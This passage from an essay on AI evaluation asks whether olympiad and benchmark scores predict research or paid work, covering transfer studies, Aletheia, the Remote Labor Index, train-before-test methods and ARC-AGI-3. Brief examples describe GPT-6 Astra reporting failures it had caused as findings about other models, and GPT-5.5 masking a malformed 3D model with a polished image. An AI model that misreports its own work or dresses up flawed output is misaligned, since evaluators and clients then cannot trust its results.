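|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| OlympiadBench (harder contest problems) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
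| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The two trained copies did almost equally well on the AIME, differing by about one problem at most out of the 30 on each year's two papers. But the fine-tuned copy had become worse at programming than the original model, while the other copy had become much better. An evaluator who knew only their 2025 AIME scores, 37% and 38%, would have had no reason to expect this difference.

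The fine-tuned copy also became much worse at following instructions. To see why, Huan and colleagues looked at which words each copy had become more or less likely to use. In responses to a request for a resignation email, fine-tuning had shifted the ranking of 158 tokens, including many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", while reinforcement learning had shifted only 14. The fine-tuned copy had apparently learned to deliberate as the larger model does, which helps with a hard problem but not with a short letter.

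Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested more than 20 existing models. For most of the models that were good at maths, the gains did not transfer to other subjects, and models trained by reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuned ones regardless of size or architecture. The models also differed in training data and much else, so the experiment with copies is stronger evidence about the training method.

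The paper summarises transfer in a single number, the transferability index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on maths tests)

An index of 100 means that a model improved as much elsewhere, in relative terms, as it did in maths. The copy trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 79.6 on the four tests of other kinds of reasoning, but without ACPBench it would be about 15. The original model did so badly on ACPBench that any decent score counts as a very large relative gain. The fine-tuned copy made the same gain on ACPBench while getting worse at programming, so the gain may reflect learning to give a usable answer more than learning to plan.

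The index is also unreliable when the maths gain is small. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on solutions that left out the larger model's long reasoning. That copy improved least at maths but got the highest index of all, 741.5, because the formula divides by the maths gain.

Reinforcement learning on maths alone raised programming scores by 11 percentage points and science scores by 15, so the training did transfer to other subjects. It raised scores on OlympiadBench, which has harder maths problems, by only 6 points, even though AIME scores roughly quadrupled. The smaller gain on OlympiadBench than in programming is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that practice helps most with similar tasks.

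These results show that *c*, the share of a preparation gain that carries over, depends on how the model practised and what it does next. We can't infer from them the value of *c* for the models that scored 42 in 2026. Companies train those models on many subjects at once, which probably prevents most of the forgetting that Huan and colleagues saw in their fine-tuned copies.

### Forecasting from what a task demands

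An evaluator could also look at what each question requires instead of relying on a contest average. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with averages using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME. That score doesn't help predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly, even if the question is known to be very easy or very hard. It is also a poor guide to the model's average on other maths tests.

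Their alternative begins with 18 scales, each rating one kind of demand in a question. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other features that make a question harder, such as its length. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above.

In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The solver has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

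Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They then tested 15 models on these questions and worked out how high a demand each model could handle on each scale. An evaluator can compare the resulting profile of abilities with the demands of a new question. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands more of the second ability than the model has.

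To make forecasts, they trained a simple statistical model on the demand ratings and the results. It predicted success on individual questions better than two standard kinds of predictor, one based on numerical summaries of the question's text and the other on a fine-tuned language model. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen before. Predicting research or office work from an olympiad also means forecasting performance on new tasks.

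This approach helps explain why a perfect IMO score predicts some things much better than others. The six problems require a lot of reasoning and almost no understanding of other people, so a score of 42 leaves much of the profile unmeasured. Six problems would also be far too few to estimate 18 abilities, even if they involved all of them.

The scales account for preparation only partly. One of them rates how unusual a question is, since a model may have seen a common type of question many times in training. But a question's rating is the same for every model, so the scale can't show whether one company has trained on a private collection of very similar problems and another hasn't.

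### From olympiad problems to open ones

Google DeepMind has published a detailed account of what happened when it turned a contest model towards research. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe Aletheia, a system that they built from the version of Gemini Deep Think that won gold at the 2025 IMO. They added several things to it:

- Newer versions of the underlying model. The January 2026 version needed about a hundredth of the computing power to match the IMO model's results on olympiad-style problems.
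- A repeating procedure in which one part of the system writes a solution, another looks for mistakes and a third revises it. This continues until the checker approves or the system reaches a limit.
- Google Search and web browsing, with extensive training in how to use them. Without these tools, the model often cited papers that didn't exist. With them, it sometimes still misquoted real ones.
- The programming language Python, which reduced calculation errors only slightly.

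The following table shows how the system did on four kinds of problem.

| Problems | Number | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs (IMO-ProofBench Advanced) | 30 | 29 | 93% overall |
| PhD-level exercises (FutureMath Basic) | Not stated | Fewer than 60% | Over 82% of the answers correct |
| Lemmas from mathematicians' recent research (FirstProof) | 10 | 6 | 6 correct, taking the better of two runs |
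| Erdős problems listed as open | 700 | 212 | 13 correct as Erdős intended |

A later model raised the olympiad score to 95%. The olympiad-style problems were also not new to Google, which had used the same set while preparing for the 2025 IMO.

On the PhD-level exercises, Aletheia probably solved about half and gave no answer for most of the others. Feng and colleagues consider it a strength that Aletheia can give up, since checking a wrong proof takes up an expert's time. An olympiad score doesn't reward this, because a blank page and a page of nonsense both get zero.

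The Erdős problems come from a website that lists questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then marked as open. They could grade 200 of its 212 answers and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the question that Erdős can't have meant, often a trivial one. IMO problem setters work hard to remove such ambiguities, so a contest hardly tests whether a model can work out what a question means.

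Of the 13 answers that addressed the intended question, five identified solutions that had already been published, and four were rediscoveries of results in the literature. The other four seemed to be new, but two of them solved only part of a problem. None of the four would have made a research paper by itself.

The success rate therefore depends on what we count. Feng and colleagues report 6.5%, or 13 of the 200 answers they could grade. Those 13 answers amount to 1.9% of all 700 problems, and the new results alone amount to 0.6%.

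The difference between contests and research probably doesn't account for the whole fall from 93%. For the Erdős problems, Aletheia used a November 2025 model that Feng and colleagues say was substantially weaker than the January model behind the other results in the table. Being open is also a poor guide to a problem's difficulty, since many of these problems had remained unsolved because few people had tried them. One from 1980 was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for the Chinese IMO team.

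FirstProof was a fairer test of research mathematics. Mathematicians with no connection to AI companies chose ten problems they had solved in their own work but not yet published, and allowed about a week for answers. Publicly available models could solve two. Aletheia's score of six counts every problem solved in either of its two runs, both of which experts judged afterwards. One run solved four and the other five, and two of the seven experts didn't accept the solution to one of the six problems.

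Feng and colleagues also checked how much the additions mattered. They gave the 13 Erdős problems to Deep Think, the contest system, running on the same model as Aletheia. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computing power as Aletheia. It also reproduced the AI's contribution to three of five research papers. So the contest procedure could already do much of this research when run on a newer model. The comparison on the Erdős problems is somewhat biased against Deep Think, because they were all problems Aletheia had solved, which left out any that only Deep Think could solve.

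Even the 2025 model that won gold at the IMO did some research. Feng and two other mathematicians had calculated certain constants in arithmetic geometry, called eigenweights, for one family of cases. When they gave the model the same problem, it found the correct answer by an argument they liked better than their own, and they replaced the proofs in their paper with it. Aletheia later calculated the eigenweights in general without human help, using methods from a field the mathematicians didn't know well. The first result is particularly good evidence of a link between contest skill and research, since the model had none of Aletheia's additions. But both results came from a larger set of research problems, and the systems made no progress on most of them.

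### Three famous problems

Some people expected models' contest scores to predict little about their other work. Epoch AI suspected in 2025 that the long calculations behind many of the models' olympiad solutions would not solve most interesting mathematical problems. Sutskever saw little reason to expect contest practice to carry over to other work. As late as March 2026, Feng and colleagues wrote that AI's independent results were short and elementary compared with typical human papers. They thought these results came more from technical tricks and wide knowledge than from what mathematicians would call creativity.

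That description went out of date within months. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

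How much people contributed to this result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with something like the team leader's advice in Tao's imaginary olympiad, and finding a promising approach can be most of the difficulty. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force.

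Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed five days after the release, and Michael Rubinstein checked it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The first version's length is therefore a poor measure of how much calculation the proof needs.

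The doubters of 2025 made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first was that a gold medal is weak evidence of research ability. Nothing that happened in 2026 refutes this, because a score can be weak evidence for something that turns out to be true. The second was that the skills behind the medals wouldn't take models far into interesting mathematics. This now looks wrong, or at least the models acquired whatever else they needed very quickly.

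All three problems still resemble contest problems in that somebody else had chosen them and stated them precisely, in two cases generations ago. Solving them is overwhelming evidence that AI can find proofs far beyond IMO level, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a good question or invent a new theory.

### Did olympiad training help?

The gold medals came first, then some minor Erdős problems, and then the Riemann hypothesis. The systems changed in almost every respect along the way, so this sequence doesn't prove that olympiad skill transfers to research.

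Aletheia had newer models, a checking procedure and web access. OpenAI's agents had far more time. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about a century, compared with nine hours for an IMO contestant. Claude had a professional mathematician guiding it. Any of these advantages could have been decisive, and so could training unrelated to olympiads.

General progress could also explain both the medals and the proofs. A larger model with better reasoning tends to do better at both contests and research, even if practising for one doesn't improve the other. The studies of IMO contestants can't rule out a shared cause either.

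A direct test would use Huan and colleagues' design on a much larger scale. A company would train two copies of an advanced model, leave olympiad-style problems out of one copy's training, and give both copies the same tools, computing power and open problems. This would be expensive, and the company would also have to filter the pretraining data, since otherwise both copies would be trained on much of the olympiad material on the web.

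The famous proofs are also a selected sample. One solved problem, however important, doesn't show how many others the same system tried and failed to solve. Aletheia's results on the Erdős problems are useful partly because Feng and colleagues reported on all 700, including the failures.

If contest scores rise shortly before research results appear, forecasters can use them as an early warning, whether or not olympiad training caused the results. The 2025 scores would have worked reasonably well for this, since Google and OpenAI, the two companies with gold medals that July, both had new mathematical results within a year. But this is a single episode involving a handful of companies, and the warning could hardly work again, because several models scored 42 in July 2026. Nobody could have used those scores to tell which model was closest to solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

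### Paid work outside mathematics

Progress looked quite different in ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

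When the index launched in October 2025, three months after the first AI gold medals, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects to the required standard. The index did not include the specialised models that won those medals, but it did include two publicly available models that MathArena had tested on the 2025 IMO. GPT-5 had averaged 16 of the 42 points, more than a third, but completed only 1.7% of the projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had averaged 13 points and completed 0.8%.

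The difference may have a lot to do with automatic marking, which is easy for a numerical answer and hard for an advertisement or a floor plan. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project that called for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model and a good-looking picture from an image generator. An evaluator had to open the 3D model in the right software to discover the flaw.

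The Center, which developed the index with Scale, also built an AI judge for these projects and calibrated it on older models. The judge estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators had found 6.3%. A developer who used such a judge to reward a model during training would often reward work that no client would accept.

Scores have since risen fast. Claude Fable 5 reached about 16% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), reached 41.3%.

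Part of the rise up to July came from better working conditions. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July, most models had $50, and Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run. Agents could also work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised their work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. These changes helped the agents much as extra time and a proofreader would help a contestant, so the increase from 2.5% to 16% overstates how much the models themselves improved.

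Exam scores would not have predicted these results well. The table compares four models' scores on the index and on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic subjects. The figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
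| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

The three Claude models ranked in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them were very different. Fable 5.2 scored about 9 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1 on the exam, and more than twice as high on the freelance projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored lowest on the exam and about the same as Opus 5.5 on the projects.

Mathematical skill doesn't reliably predict skill even in a field as close to it as software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on two indices from Epoch AI, each combining several tests. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The gap is small, and both models are very good at both subjects, but a buyer who used the maths scores to choose between them for programming would have picked the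 weaker one.

How hard a task is for people isn't a good guide to whether a model can do it, either. On coding tasks, models tend to succeed less often as the tasks take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music.

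The freelance projects are also more clearly defined than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but they note that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. For instance, the index leaves out any project that involves talking to the client. A model could score very highly on it and still be unable to take over a whole job.

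Epoch AI has tried a messier test, using tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that a human employee would have to meet. That is less impressive than it sounds, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the pieces of work. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

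The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was assigned to test other AI models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported these failures as a major finding about those models' abilities. An olympiad problem would not have exposed this weakness, because its writers have already checked that the question makes sense.

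## How can evaluators allow for preparation?

Most developers disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to estimate how many points a model gained from practice, so evaluators can't subtract those points from its score. The best-tested alternative is to give every model more practice.

### Giving every model the same training

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that take several steps. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023. At about that time, developers began to mention in their technical reports practices that may amount to training on the test task, such as adding examples of instructions and answers to the pretraining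 text.

Models with more pretraining usually score higher, so the researchers fitted a formula that allows for the computing power each model had used:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

*A* is the model's accuracy and *C* is its pretraining computing power. Below a threshold *c*, models score *r*, no better than guessing. Above *c*, accuracy rises at a rate of α, and ε is noise. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

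The newer models might have learned more from the same computing power, or they might only have had more practice with such questions. To find out, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material and tested them again, and the newer models' advantage almost disappeared. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems.

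| Comparison | Advantage before equal training (percentage points) | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer models over older ones, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra practice over older models without it, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with extra practice over older models without it, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The last two rows come from a check on the method. The researchers made copies of older models and gave only the copies extra practice, which produced gaps much like those between newer and older models. They then trained both groups on the same material, and the gaps closed. This check is the most convincing part of the paper because we know preparation caused the gaps.

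Another experiment suggests that the newer models had not simply memorised test questions. Evaluators usually score two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In this format newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice. Similarly, the American pupils did well only on their district's usual maths test.

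Equal training also changed which models looked best. At first, the Qwen 1.5 models were clearly ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia, and the Pythia models seemed to do no better than guessing. After the extra training, none of the three families was better than the others.

The method works because practice has diminishing returns. The older models gained a lot from the extra training, while the newer ones gained little. If every practice problem raised scores by the same amount, equal extra training would leave the better-prepared models just as far ahead. So evaluators must provide enough practice that a little more would hardly help anyone.

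Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare preparing models for well-known tests with training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers didn't ban the practice, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train. The researchers think it is similarly futile to stop developers from preparing their models.

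### Do the tests then agree?

If preparation distorts scores, giving models equal preparation should make different tests rank them more similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, checked this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then tested each one on new questions from the same benchmark.

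They measured agreement with Kendall's tau (τ), which compares how two tests order every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they agree no more than by chance, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Without the extra training, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order, ignoring ties. With equal training, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, so disagreements fell by half. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two maths benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

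Zhang and colleagues also checked how well one number per model could account for its scores on all 24 benchmarks. The best such number explained 70% of the variance before equal training and 86% afterwards. Much of what had looked like specialised talent may therefore have been uneven preparation. In the blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang compares ordinary testing to an exam in which some students happen to have taken courses that overlap with the questions.

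The fine-tuning itself might have created this agreement. To check, the researchers measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, results on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings afterward (τ = 0.78), so the rankings seem to reflect differences that already existed between these models. The agreement was weaker (τ = 0.51) for models already trained to follow instructions.

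The agreement is less impressive because the models varied so much in size. The largest had 14 billion parameters and the smallest 70 million, a 200-fold difference, and the single factor rose with pretraining compute. Several school tests given to a group ranging from six-year-olds to undergraduates would also agree on most of the ranking. We can't tell from the study whether equal training would help separate several advanced models that all score 42 at the IMO. The benchmarks were also mostly multiple choice, and none required a long proof.

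Fine-tuning can also be difficult in practice, because some companies don't easily let outsiders do it and many benchmarks no longer come with training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which models practise through reinforcement learning without a separate training set. This method made the rankings on two maths benchmarks agree about as well as fine-tuning did, but an evaluator still needs enough access to change the model.

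### What would equal preparation mean for a person?

No people took part in these experiments, and it isn't obvious how they could. Giving a student and a model the same number of problems would be impractical. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train one version of its 2026 IMO model on 9,597 problems. At an hour per problem and Evan Chen's pace of 10 to 20 hours a week, a student would need between 9 and 18 years to work through that many. Giving them equal practice time makes no more sense, because a developer can fit more practice into an hour by adding chips.

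The definition of equal preparation closest to the experiments is that each entrant has trained until more practice hardly helps. The strongest IMO contestants may be near that point after years of training, and the most advanced models may be too. If so, their preparation is already equal in this sense, and their scores show how far each can get. But the scores don't show how much practice each one needed, which most people have in mind when they call a student talented.

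### Matching instructions and practice

Comparative psychologists, who test the abilities of different species, have long had to deal with differences in experience. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) explain that researchers testing an animal's navigation usually observe how it behaves the first time it sees a particular type of maze. Earlier training on similar mazes would spoil the experiment. AI researchers, by contrast, routinely train a system on many mazes and test it on new ones of the same type.

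But a good experiment allows some prior experience. A rat in a maze can already walk, see and smell food, so its failure to find the food is evidence about its memory or navigation. An AI system may not know how to get around an obstacle, so Beyret and colleagues provide a virtual playground where systems can learn such basics before the test. Similarly, an evaluator can reasonably teach a model the format of an exam while withholding practice in the skill the exam is supposed to measure.

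Andrew Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024) shows how a small difference in preparation can reverse a result. It tests sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", in which one clause sits inside another and each verb has to match the right noun. Earlier researchers had concluded that models handled these sentences less reliably than people, but only the people had received instructions and training first. When Lampinen gave the models a short prompt, with much less content than the human training, large models did better than the people had. The earlier data also suggested that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

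So the earlier comparison had partly measured the effect of a training session. The literature review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related problem. Models do worse when researchers ask them directly whether a sentence is grammatical than when researchers compare the probabilities they assign to different sentences. Infants and animals can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as poor motor control. The review adds that a test can also overstate a model's ability, since the model might get high marks by using a shallow shortcut.

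Supposedly ordinary participants also vary in experience. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) reports a pilot in which 29 people who had never taken part in a language-processing study judged whether one sentence followed from another. Compared with 67 people whom the researchers had not screened for experience, they did better with helpful instructions and much worse with misleading ones. The newcomers apparently followed the instructions, while some of the others may have guessed what the researchers wanted.

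This principle makes the general hints Google gave Gemini for the 2025 IMO look less unfair, since nearly every contestant has heard similar advice from a coach. A hint about a particular problem would be different, because no coach could have given it before the exam.

Evaluators should nearly always match the instructions, since doing so takes little effort. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. But this equalises only the last few minutes or hours of preparation, not the contestant's five years of olympiad training or the model's millions of practice attempts.

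### Testing a genre that nobody has practised

Evaluators can also allow for years of practice by choosing a test that practice doesn't help with. François Chollet recommended such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, not the skills it already has. By this standard, if a student and a model began with the same knowledge and reached the same score, the one that needed less practice would be more intelligent.

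Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. Its tasks take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses simple games instead. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few controls but no instructions, and must work out both the rules and the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

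Players score better if they need fewer actions than people do. This penalises a system that tries everything, and roughly measures how much experience the system needs to understand a new game. But the score counts only actions, so a model can do an enormous amount of reasoning between them without losing points. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the model learned in little time or with little computing power.

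The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is unusually thorough. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, describes 458 members of the public who played in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They saw each game once, had one attempt, and received the same information as the AI systems.

ARC Prize (2026) launched the test with the statement that "Humans score 100%", against 0.26% for the best AI. The human figure means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person completes them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, participants completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, only 2 of 14 people succeeded. The baseline for the number of actions is the median among people who completed the level, so it also leaves out many of the weaker players.

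ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player as the baseline. It switched to the median player because one lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could reach. Together with another scoring adjustment, the switch raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but "human level" still depends on which humans the evaluator chooses.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one set of runs, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. These results are some of the best evidence that an advanced model can do more than repeat what it has practised. They also surprised the test's makers, who had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games.

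Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. Its best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had already found that similar settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

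The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for ranking models. The other harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the participants in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs. Human participants had nothing similar, so ARC Prize treats those scores as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

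### How long does a genre stay new?

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.26% to 99.9% in less than six months. A new genre may soon become one that developers train for, and ARC Prize believes this has already happened to its first two tests.

The official test questions for ARC-AGI-1 and 2 are private and every task is different, so a model can't memorise the answers. But a developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them and check the solutions, and then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, very little about the private questions would be unfamiliar to the model. The developer would have trained it on the test task without using any of the test questions.

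ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC tasks represent colours as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The prompt never mentioned ARC or the colours, but the model's reasoning used the correct colours, so its training data evidently included ARC material. The test doesn't show how much practice the model had or how many points it gained as a result, and ARC Prize accepts that the exposure may have been incidental.

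The winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition also rose fast, from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, when four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked system that scored 87% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on the one for ARC-AGI-3. For each contest, one of the chosen submissions used a model with extra reinforcement learning. The system didn't train on the test games themselves, and Frieder attributes its success to many design choices rather than any single one. So practice probably helped, but it doesn't fully explain the scores.

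We know even less about Astra. Anyone could practise on the 25 public games, and people and AI systems had submitted nearly a million results on public games by the time ARC Prize released its human data. OpenAI might have trained Astra on similar games, or Astra might be much better at learning. The choice of harness can't explain the whole gap, since even 62.7% is far above 0.26%.

A new genre is most informative soon after its release, before developers have time to prepare for it. The private problems should also differ in kind from any public examples, as the ARC-AGI-3 report recommends. Evaluators should report the test date with the score, because the same score a year later would be weaker evidence of an ability to learn.

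An evaluator could use the same idea in mathematics by inventing a small formal system with its own rules, giving students and models the same two-page introduction, and testing both after every few worked examples. An entrant whose score rose faster would be learning faster from those examples. The test would remove most of the advantage of knowing thousands of olympiad problems, though differences between the students' schooling and the models' pretraining would still affect the scores.

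### Describing the preparation and the people

When evaluators can't equalise preparation, they can at least describe it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls for one form of this. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, including two years of the AIME, to find exact copies, near-duplicates and tasks with a similar meaning.

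A check like this is useful, but it mainly detects contamination. For a contest, developers should also say how many problems of the same genre they used, where the problems came from, and whether they chose their training methods by testing them on past papers. Companies may not want to publish exact figures, but even a range such as "between 10,000 and 100,000 olympiad problems" would be much more useful than no figure.

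Evaluators often describe the people in a comparison just as poorly. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports from a toolkit for testing models that work with images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time people had.

Published standards now cover much of what is missing. *BetterBench* (2024), a system for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this criterion only if the benchmark's developers report human performance and explain how they measured it. They should also say whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, has more detailed requirements:

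- The number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them.
- Statistics on their performance, and the conditions in which they took the test.
- Any important differences between the human test and the AI test.
- If there is no human baseline, the reason for leaving it out and what the evaluators used instead.

The IMO does well on most of these points, but its contestants are a very unusual group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, most of whom would probably score close to zero on an olympiad paper. Neither group is the right baseline for every purpose, so anyone who claims that a model has reached "human level" should specify the comparison group.

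The IMO's records also lack information about training. The organisers could ask contestants how many hours they had practised, for how many years and with what coaching. Self-reported hours are unreliable, but they would be easy to collect and would help economists find out whether heavily trained students have different careers from lightly trained students with the same score.

Disclosing preparation is not enough to correct a score for it. A reader who learns that a model trained on 10,000 olympiad problems still doesn't know how many points the training added. Outsiders also usually can't verify what a company says about its own data.

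### Which method suits which claim?

The right method depends on which of the three kinds of claim an evaluator wants to make.

| Claim | Most useful evidence | Does preparation need an adjustment? |
|---|---|---|
| The system can solve problems of this kind | New problems, competent grading and repeated runs | No |
| The system is as able as a medallist | Matched instructions and conditions, a described human baseline, and tests in new genres | Yes, but no current method can do it fully |
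| The system will do well at research or other work | Direct tests of that work, or equal training if the user plans to train the model further | Only if direct tests are impossible or the work will change |

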